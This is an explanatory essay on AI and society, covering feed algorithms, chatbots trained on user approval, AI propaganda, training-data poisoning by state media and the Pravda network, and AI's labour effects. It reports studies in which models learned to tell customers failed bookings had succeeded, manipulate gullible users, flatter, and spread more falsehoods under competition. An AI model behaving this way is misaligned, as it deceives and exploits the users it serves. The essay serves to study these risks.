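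This explanation has a weakness. Only 24 per cent of Gauthier and colleagues' participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to choose for themselves, and people who chose it may respond differently from everyone else. The researchers found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones, such as a desire for control.

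The results also depend on what each experiment changed. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil posts by almost half but increased posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. These changes could offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one element of the feed. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, so the participants who kept the algorithm were not using the usual version. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers on the Meta study, points out in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that the results apply only to the algorithms of autumn 2020.

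The common claim that engagement algorithms make people hate their political opponents has mixed support. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm showed people more hostile posts, and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts make people somewhat more hostile. But when Gauthier and colleagues tested the whole effect directly, they found that X's algorithm changed people's opinions about issues without changing their feelings about the parties. This may be because switching feeds changes exposure to hostile posts much less than Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension did.

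A move to the right is also not in itself a harm to the user. Some users would welcome it, and the complaint is that they did not choose it. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on people's life satisfaction.

All these experiments could miss a larger effect because they change the feeds of only a small share of a platform's users. If politicians and journalists have learned to write angrier posts because the algorithm promotes them, those posts appear in chronological feeds too. To measure this effect, researchers would need to change the algorithm for a whole community.

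### Chatbots trained on approval

A feed can only choose among existing posts, but a developer can train a chatbot to write whatever wins approval.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model. In each round, it talked to users played by another language model. These simulated users gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and training then made the approved kinds of answer more likely. The model already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every setting, but it picked up harmful habits within a few rounds. For instance, when a ticket-booking tool failed, it learned to tell the customer that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

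At first all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. So the researchers ran therapy-like conversations in which as few as 2 per cent of users rewarded it, and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged them in habits such as drug use, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company looking at average satisfaction would not notice the problem.

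Standard tests often failed to catch the problem. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into the process, the model did better on safety tests but kept most of its harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter the training conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, and the model was given descriptions of how gullible they were. Chatbots seldom get such descriptions of real people, but one that remembers months of conversation might be able to infer how gullible a user is.

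A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, and the company began to withdraw the update within days. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests and a trial with some users had gone well, but a few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. As in the simulation, some of the users whose ratings might have revealed the problem enjoyed the flattery.

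Chatbots continued to flatter users after that update. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. When people discussed real quarrels with a chatbot, those given a sycophantic one became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They still rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. This resembles the worked example, in which approval rises while something people value falls.

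Some products also discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes a test of how six companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, respond to a goodbye. GPT played the user, chatted for a few turns and then said it was logging off. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and identified six manipulative tactics, including implying that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye. Because the users were simulated, this test is evidence only of what the apps do. Later experiments in the same paper used real people and found that such replies kept them chatting for longer, often out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

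The cause of the apps' behavior is less clear. A company might have designed the goodbyes, the model might have copied clingy characters from fiction, or training on engagement might have produced them. If the company designed them, the chatbot is doing what its developer wants, so it is aligned under the definition used here, and the conflict is between the company and the customer.

### Competing for an audience

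Companies, candidates and influencers also use language models to win over other people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effects of training models to do this. Two small open-weight models, from the Qwen and Llama families, wrote pitches for real products, statements for real election candidates and posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who each chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages and, in one version, on the audience's stated reasons. Another model checked the messages for falsehoods, and human raters checked that model's accuracy.

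El and Zou's abstract reports alarming relative increases, including a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement alongside a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation. The absolute rates, shown here for the version that learned from the audience's reasons, are easier to judge. "False" refers to misdescribed products in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | False messages before training | False messages after training |
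|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful and were not directly rewarded for lying. This supports the main claim that competition for approval can produce deception as a by-product.

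The claim that models succeed more by being less honest has weaker support. Qwen became less honest about products but gained almost nothing by it, while Llama won more contests on social media and spread less disinformation. The abstract also pairs some results that do not belong together, such as Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes and Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation.

El and Zou tested one result on people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2 per cent of the time, much as the simulated customers had. So the gain in sales appeal seems real, at least for a first impression. But the contests ended before any customer could receive the product, discover that the description was wrong and leave a bad review.

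### Advertising in chatbots

Until 2026, ChatGPT earned money from its users mainly through subscriptions. In February of that year, OpenAI began testing advertisements with American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It said it would label advertisements, keep them separate from answers, and not let advertisers influence those answers or see users' conversations. It also ruled out showing advertisements to people under 18 or beside conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics. By September, The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) was describing advertising as moving into Google's Gemini as well.

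The rule that separates advertisements from answers matters most, because people are bad at noticing when a chatbot breaks it. Brian Tang and Kang Shin of the University of Michigan, with colleagues, built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its replies and tested it on 179 people (Tang and Shin 2026, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*). The participants struggled to spot the advertisements and tended to prefer the answers that contained hidden ones. Many said the chatbot had influenced their decisions. These self-reports are weaker evidence than purchases would be, but the experiment does count against the hope that users would notice hidden advertising and go elsewhere.

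Nothing in the experiment suggests that OpenAI breaks its rule, and outsiders could look for violations by comparing the answers given to accounts with and without advertisements. But a company that follows such a rule still earns more from advertisements when people use its chatbot more, and it can encourage more use with a friendlier, more flattering model that never mentions a product. OpenAI said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but outsiders would find this much harder to check. Companies can also use what people tell a chatbot to choose the advertisements they see, as Meta has done since December 2025.

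### Do honest products win?

Defenders of the industry can reply that the market already punishes most of this. A subscriber usually pays the same however long they chat, and every extra message adds to the company's computing bill, so a company that earns its money from subscriptions should want to solve the user's problem quickly. A chatbot that lies will get a bad reputation, and users who find one tiresome can switch to one of several others.

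Some of the evidence supports them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days because of complaints rather than a court order. Honesty may also reduce engagement less than critics assume. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement when they pushed hostile posts down the feed, and hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. The experiment could have missed a modest loss, since participants reshared 0.46 per cent of posts with the calmer feed and 0.74 per cent without it, a gap that chance could explain. Still, if a platform can become noticeably less hostile while losing so little engagement, its business model does not fully explain why it has not done so.

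Competition can also discourage restraint. Iyer reports that Meta users who lost its engagement-ranking algorithm spent 36 per cent more time on TikTok and 20 per cent more on YouTube. A company that gave up engagement ranking on its own might therefore lose users to rivals that kept it, without much benefit to those users. A rule that bound all the platforms would avoid this problem.

A company that sells subscriptions earns nothing from each extra minute of use, but it still needs people to renew. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them, and they would presumably be more willing to pay for it. Companion apps commonly sell subscriptions, yet they still make it awkward to say goodbye. A proper test would compare chatbots that differ only in how users pay for them, and none of these experiments does that.

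Reputation probably protects users best against faults they can discover and trace to the chatbot. A traveller whose chatbot invented a booking will find out at the airport. Someone whose chatbot wrongly took their side in a quarrel may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship, and someone who buys a kettle that the chatbot was secretly advertising may be happy with it. Reputation offers the least protection to the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' simulation. If a chatbot treats 98 in every 100 people well, most of its reviews will be good, and the two it treats badly may also rate it highly.

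## Does AI make propaganda more effective?

A propagandist cares what people believe about politics, while a company that wants people to keep using its product need not. To change opinions, a propagandist has to produce material, get it in front of people and persuade them. Governments also try to control the sources people consult for themselves, which used to be mainly newspapers and broadcasters and now include chatbots. AI might help a lot with one of these tasks and hardly at all with another.

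### Producing the material

Before language models, large propaganda campaigns needed large staffs. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency used 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is only two or three items per person each week, although the staff also ran hundreds of accounts, pages and groups.

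Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested whether a language model could write persuasive propaganda. They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write new articles on the same themes. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, one of which was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. Agreement was 24.4 per cent among people who had read nothing on the subject, 43.5 per cent among those who had read a GPT-3 article, and 47.4 per cent among those who had read the original propaganda.

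Agreement reached 52.7 per cent with better instructions and only the best of three articles on each subject. However, Goldstein and colleagues picked the best articles by looking at the survey results, so some of them probably scored highest by chance. A propagandist would have to choose before knowing how readers would respond.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) later examined what happened when a real propaganda campaign adopted AI. DC Weekly posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. It then began using GPT-3 to rewrite other outlets' stories. The researchers could date the change because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. One article included a note that it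 "favors Republicans and Trump".

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during its busier period beforehand. Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about Ukraine from before and after the switch. They found no significant difference in how persuasive the articles were or how credible readers thought the site was.

The operators may have changed other things at the same time. Copying an article under the old method also took only a few seconds, and the site averaged about 94 articles a day over the eight months that Wack and colleagues studied. Besides adding volume, AI let the operators take a story from a mainstream source and give it the desired slant, whereas before they had needed sources that already had the slant. The rewritten text also no longer matched anything in a search engine, which makes the copying harder to spot.

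Wack and colleagues say the site covered a wider range of topics too. They had a statistical model divide each article among 28 topics, and calculated its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the article that belongs to topic $i$. An article on a single topic scores zero. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Strictly, this means that individual articles mixed more topics, which could happen even if all of them resembled one another. The wider range of sources is better evidence for the claim. The site also wrote much more about guns and crime, even after Wack and colleagues allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

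The researchers did not measure how many people read the extra articles. DC Weekly's successes were more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people, including some members of Congress, repeated on social media. The routine articles mainly made the site look like a real newspaper. Mass-produced articles can therefore help a propagandist even if almost nobody reads them, a benefit that the argument from limited attention tends to leave out. But DC Weekly already looked like a newspaper when it was copying its articles.

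### Persuading people in conversation

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and moved participants about 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, compared with people who had no such conversation.

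| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most promising of 12 or more draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
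| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The last row gives some reason to doubt a common fear, that companies will combine surveillance with AI to find the argument that works on each person. The models had only a participant's opinion, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and political party. A record of years of private messages might help more, but we can't assume that it would.

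Choosing among draft replies raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching one version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so safeguards at the big AI companies would not stop a determined propagandist from using one.

The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims were false. Asking the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. Yet lying did not seem to help in itself. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, much as El and Zou's models spread more disinformation after being trained to win votes.

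These models are old by now, and until recently it was unclear whether any model could persuade people better than a skilled human could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human persuaders competing for cash prizes. The AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters by 4.6, even though the 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and had paid time to prepare.

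Coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI only a little. The debaters wrote about 54 words every minute and a half, while the AI wrote almost 300 at once. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come more from the quantity of argument than from eloquence. Participants were also bad at noticing errors, and their sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

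The same team tested real behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which chatbots shifted voters' preferences.

Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 study, about two-fifths of GPT-4o's influence remained after a month. When the team went back to 2,782 participants after five to ten months, the newer models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months.

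All these participants were taking part in online surveys, mostly for pay, and a campaign would have to find voters who will discuss policy with a machine for nothing. The average change in opinion across an electorate is

$$\Delta = a \times p,$$

where $a$ is the share of voters who have the conversation and $p$ is its effect on each of them. Suppose 1 per cent do, and that they respond as the participants did. Then the average opinion moves by 0.13 points at once, and less than a year later only 0.02 points are left. A campaign could repeat the conversations just before polling day, but it would again need people who want to talk.

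Labeling propaganda as AI-generated would not protect people much. The EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, but *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that political messages were about as persuasive when they were labeled as when they weren't.

### Finding an audience

Propagandists can get around this difficulty by making an opinion look popular, which requires many apparent supporters but no long conversation. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of groups of AI agents that imitate human communities online. A person who sees dozens of apparent neighbours agree may conclude that most people share their opinion.

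Schroeder and colleagues are making a forecast, and they say the ultimate impact is "not predetermined". *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies their idea to Africa, uses the word "swarm" only for agents that keep up identities over time, share information, adapt to people's reactions and act with some independence. The components of such swarms exist, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Fake accounts that people direct are different, and the Internet Research Agency ran many of them without language models.

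Most of the operations that companies have documented so far are of this older kind. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one that OpenAI reported in October 2026, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. They tried to place almost 100 of these articles in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some outlets published them. The articles reached the outlets' existing readers, so the operatives did not have to build an audience. AI helped them write well enough to get past an editor in a foreign country, which used to take a fluent writer.

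Such reports are incomplete because OpenAI can see what people do with its own models, but would miss an operation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. The operations that it does catch may not have influenced anybody.

Reaching people also remains an obstacle for propagandists, because platforms can demand proof of identity and remove fake accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues expect these checks to become stricter as AI improves. A popular chatbot does not have this problem, because hundreds of millions of people start conversations with one every week, sometimes about politics. A government that could influence the chatbot's answers could reach these people without fake accounts.

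### Influencing what chatbots learn

Governments already influence language models' answers, partly without intending to. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens, using China as its main case.

The researchers first searched a public collection of training text for passages that overlapped with newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government or with material from an official study app. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had already spread to other sites before it was collected.

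Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the team gave commercial models the first half of phrases distinctive of state media. The models completed between 3 and 10 per cent of the phrases correctly, probably because they had seen them in training.

Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its original training data, on government-scripted news. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 of these articles gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. The original model's answer to "Is China an autocracy?" was that it is, while the answer after training on 64,000 scripted articles was that China is a democratic country. Training on other Chinese text also made the model's answers more favourable, but by less.

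If commercial models learn in the same way, they should give more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese one more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time. The pattern held for questions that real users had asked. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their own borders, models' answers in that language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

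The evidence from 37 countries is only a correlation, and the Llama experiment may not resemble how companies train much larger models. But it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all the evidence. This can happen without a conspiracy, because state media are free to read, repetitive and plentiful, while many good newspapers charge for access. Developers who collect free text therefore get a lot of state media. Herman and Chomsky made a similar point about reporters who rely on official sources.

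Whether this amplifies propaganda depends on what people would have read otherwise. Someone in China who gets an answer slightly flattering to the government from a foreign chatbot might otherwise have read the state newspaper, and could now be better informed. A Chinese speaker in Canada who used to read several newspapers could be worse off. The chatbot also doesn't show where the flattering phrases came from, so users have less reason to discount them.

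### Planting propaganda for chatbots to find

Some propagandists now write text intended for AI systems. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of articles with the help of AI. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched for these articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use to train AI models. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

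That is still a tiny part of an archive with billions of pages, and a page in the archive may not end up in a model. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found that a large Llama model could reproduce an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. But it could not get the same model to reproduce anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The archive's software could not read the text on a pro-Chinese network's pages because of the way they loaded it. DFRLab could not test whether models had memorised Pravda's articles, because most of them are newer than the model. It predicts that they will "almost certainly" skew future answers, which is more confident than this evidence justifies.

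A chatbot can also pick up propaganda when it searches the web, and audits of this seem to disagree widely. The largest is Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). Others include *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), and a study by the think tank Demos, summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers | Share that repeated the claims |
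|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Kremlin falsehoods | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims by one sanctioned Russian organisation | 3,000 | about 17% |
| GDI | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | 256 | about 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives and news about Ukraine | nearly 90,000 | under 10%, even on Kremlin narratives |

The choice of questions explains much of the difference. GDI deliberately asked about "data voids", subjects that reputable outlets have hardly covered, so a search finds mostly propaganda. One of the two models it tested was Claude Sonnet 5, but Greene and Shapiro, who asked a much broader set of questions, found that Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's account of events. A March 2025 report by the company NewsGuard, which put the rate at 33 per cent, also used obscure questions, and its count included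 some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

Greene and Shapiro's rate is the better guide to what an ordinary user will see, but a propagandist can choose the subject. A newly invented story creates its own data void because no reputable outlet has written about it yet. A person who hears the rumour and asks a chatbot to check it may get the propagandist's own website in reply. That person still has to hear the false story somewhere else first.

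ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, found that chatbots cited more Russian state sources when the user's question was already biased. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik in 2022, but Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still give users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). However, a chatbot can provide this content without endorsing it, and a reader may want to know what RT says.

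### Owners who steer their chatbots

The company that runs a chatbot can influence its politics much more directly. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, admitted that a change had steered its chatbot Grok towards a particular political topic. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. The Chinese government regulates AI developers, and the answers of DeepSeek's R1 model closely followed the government's political preferences.

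These cases show that steering is possible and sometimes clumsy, but not how many users changed their minds. It would be harder to notice a chatbot that argued well for one party's policies and only adequately for the other's. Hackenburg and colleagues worry about this because it would give power to whoever supplies the model, even if everyone had equal access to it. Competition gives some protection because users can ask two chatbots the same question, but few will do that unless they already suspect bias.

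AI's persuasive power can also correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, and others in which it talked people into them. Ahmed reports that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories when the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested them between February and August 2026. In Demos's audit, 52 per cent of answers directly refuted the Russian claims. A chatbot that keeps supplying facts is a good tool for correcting people if the facts are right. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

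### Evidence from elections

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), people expected the 2024 US presidential election to be the "first AI election", but Felix Simon and Altay think this expectation was exaggerated.

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026. Before November's midterm elections, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material, most of which did not disclose the use of AI (Raw Story, *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads*, 2026). Spending on AI-generated advertisements had passed $137 million by mid-October (Walker, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, 2026). Most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes.

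If the two counts cover roughly the same advertisements, campaigns spent about $600,000 per advertisement. Most of that presumably paid for airtime, which AI has not made cheaper.

Neither count shows whether the advertisements changed any votes. To find out, researchers would need to compare voters who saw an AI-generated attack with similar voters who saw an ordinary one, because a campaign without AI would still have attacked its opponent. Ordinary attacks may have little effect, judging by the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram.

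AI could also do slower damage that would not show up in the result of one election. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) describes experts' worry that voters will start to doubt genuine recordings. Chatbots are little help so far in telling real material from fake, since most of those the Brennan Center tested could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

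### Which stages AI amplifies

AI clearly increases the output of propaganda, but the experiments on persuasion are stronger evidence of added harm because they found AI more persuasive than skilled humans. The results apply to people willing to have a long conversation, and most of the effect fades within months.

The evidence that AI amplifies propaganda is weakest for distribution. Fake accounts and planted articles are old methods, and autonomous swarms are still mainly a prediction. Felix Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that demand limits misinformation therefore still holds fairly well for articles, posts and fake videos that compete for attention.

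It works less well for chatbots, because people go to them with questions and often want answers they can trust. State media already affect some of those answers, though probably less than a chatbot's owner could by instructing it directly. The most worrying combination would be a very persuasive model, hundreds of millions of willing users, and an owner or government that wanted to change their politics. Each part exists, but no study has yet measured how the combination affects public opinion.

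## Does AI concentrate wealth and market power?

An AI company could gain political power without persuading anyone of anything, if it became very rich while many other people lost their incomes. Matthew Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, argued in June 2026 that this danger deserves more attention because it requires neither bad actors nor faulty machines. Butterick is a designer, programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits against AI companies, so he has a stake in the subject. His argument has four steps:

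1. AI companies mainly sell a replacement for labour, and investors value them accordingly.
2. As employers buy it, income shifts from workers to the owners of capital.
3. People who lose economic weight also lose political weight. They have less power to bargain, and they come to depend on AI companies for "goodies", his word for the cheap or free goods that the companies promise.
4. Liberal democracy erodes as citizens and government align themselves with the companies' interests, even if AI works as intended and living standards rise.

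Economists have measured parts of the first two steps. The last two are forecasts, which Butterick supports mainly with historical comparisons.

One of these is a tomato-picking machine, which Butterick takes from a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner. The University of California developed the machine in the 1950s. It was very productive, but only large growers could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. The harm came from the machine's success, so Butterick thinks making AI reliable won't solve the problem.

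In 1964 the United States ended the bracero programme, which had let growers hire Mexican labourers for the harvest, so some growers might have given up even without the harvester.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the harvester favoured large growers by being expensive to buy, whereas a two-person law firm can rent the same AI model as a huge one. Butterick expects wealth and power to concentrate in the AI companies instead. A firm that replaces its staff with AI can produce its work cheaply, but so can its rivals, and the work loses much of its market value. The AI company can also see which uses make money and start selling to the final customers itself. If he is right, AI companies will gain, and many of the firms that bought their products will lose along with their workers.

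### Are employers replacing workers?

AI has shrunk fewer workforces than employers expected. In a McKinsey survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14 per cent said in the next survey that it had (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*).

Even so, there are signs of trouble in American white-collar employment. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the country had 1.5 million (about 4.5 per cent) fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The decline happened mostly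 because employers stopped hiring, not because they laid people off.

The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the shortfall. The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued, so it compares today with a world that had neither AI nor a pandemic.

Studies that compare workers with one another are more informative. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in other occupations. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate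 as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy.

Whether AI caused this is disputed. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, remains when the researchers leave out technology firms, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But it shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it appeared before many people used generative AI.

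Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give a further reason for doubt. They measured how much worse young workers had done in exposed industries than in others, and subtracted the same difference for older workers. In government data up to the end of 2025, this left a relative decline of about 16 per cent. But the same industries showed declines of about 15 and 18 per cent after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI chatbots existed. Young office workers seem to suffer in many kinds of downturn. Older workers in these industries lost jobs after the earlier recessions but apparently have not this time, which does look new.

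Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* links Danish surveys of AI use to official records of pay and hours. It rules out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's launch. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same for early-career jobs.

Those two years ended before AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, were in wide use. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski and his colleagues (2026) studied agents using 34.8 million American job advertisements. They measured a company's exposure by how closely its share price moved with the total use of agents. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent, companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.7 per cent lower growth in advertisements over six months. The fall was concentrated in jobs below senior level.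 Exposure to AI in general did not predict growth in advertisements once they accounted for agents. The study measures exposure indirectly and counts advertisements rather than jobs, but the result suggests that studies of chatbots may be a poor guide to the effects of agents.

AI has probably begun to reduce the hiring of young office workers in the United States, though nobody has established by how much. It has not replaced workers on a mass scale, though some forecast that it will.

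### Who gets the income?

Income does not necessarily shift to owners when there are fewer junior jobs. A model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo helps explain when it does. In the model, production consists of many tasks, and firms give each one to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves tasks to machines, which reduces labour's share of income. It also cuts costs, so firms can produce more and need more people for the remaining tasks. New technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines, which raises labour's share.

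The condition for wages to fall follows from a simple identity. If $w$ is the average wage, $s$ is labour's share of income and $y$ is output per worker, then

$$w = s \times y.$$

Wages fall if automation reduces labour's share $s$ by a larger factor than it raises output per worker $y$. If the share drops from 60 to 54 per cent, for example, output per worker has to rise by more than 11 per cent (60 ÷ 54 ≈ 1.11) for wages to grow.

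This makes mediocre automation especially bad for workers. If a machine is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces, that person loses the task but output hardly rises. Butterick suspects that some companies lay off staff before AI works, because they expect that it will. In this model, such layoffs would reduce wages more than excellent AI would, at least while people still do plenty of tasks better than machines.

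Butterick's evidence for the shift of income describes a trend that began long before chatbots and that AI might amplify. He says American productivity grew by 96.7 per cent and wages by 91.3 per cent between 1948 and 1973, and that since then productivity has grown by 74.4 per cent and wages by only 9.2 per cent. He also says wages would be more than double if they had kept up, but on his own figures they would be about 60 per cent higher. The figures match a series from the Economic Policy Institute that ends in 2013 and covers typical workers, so some of the income those workers missed out on went to highly paid employees and not to owners.

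Research on pay since ChatGPT is inconsistent. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found slower real wage growth where people use AI most, especially among the lowest paid, and no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found that employment changed more than base pay. Neither study measures labour's share of national income.

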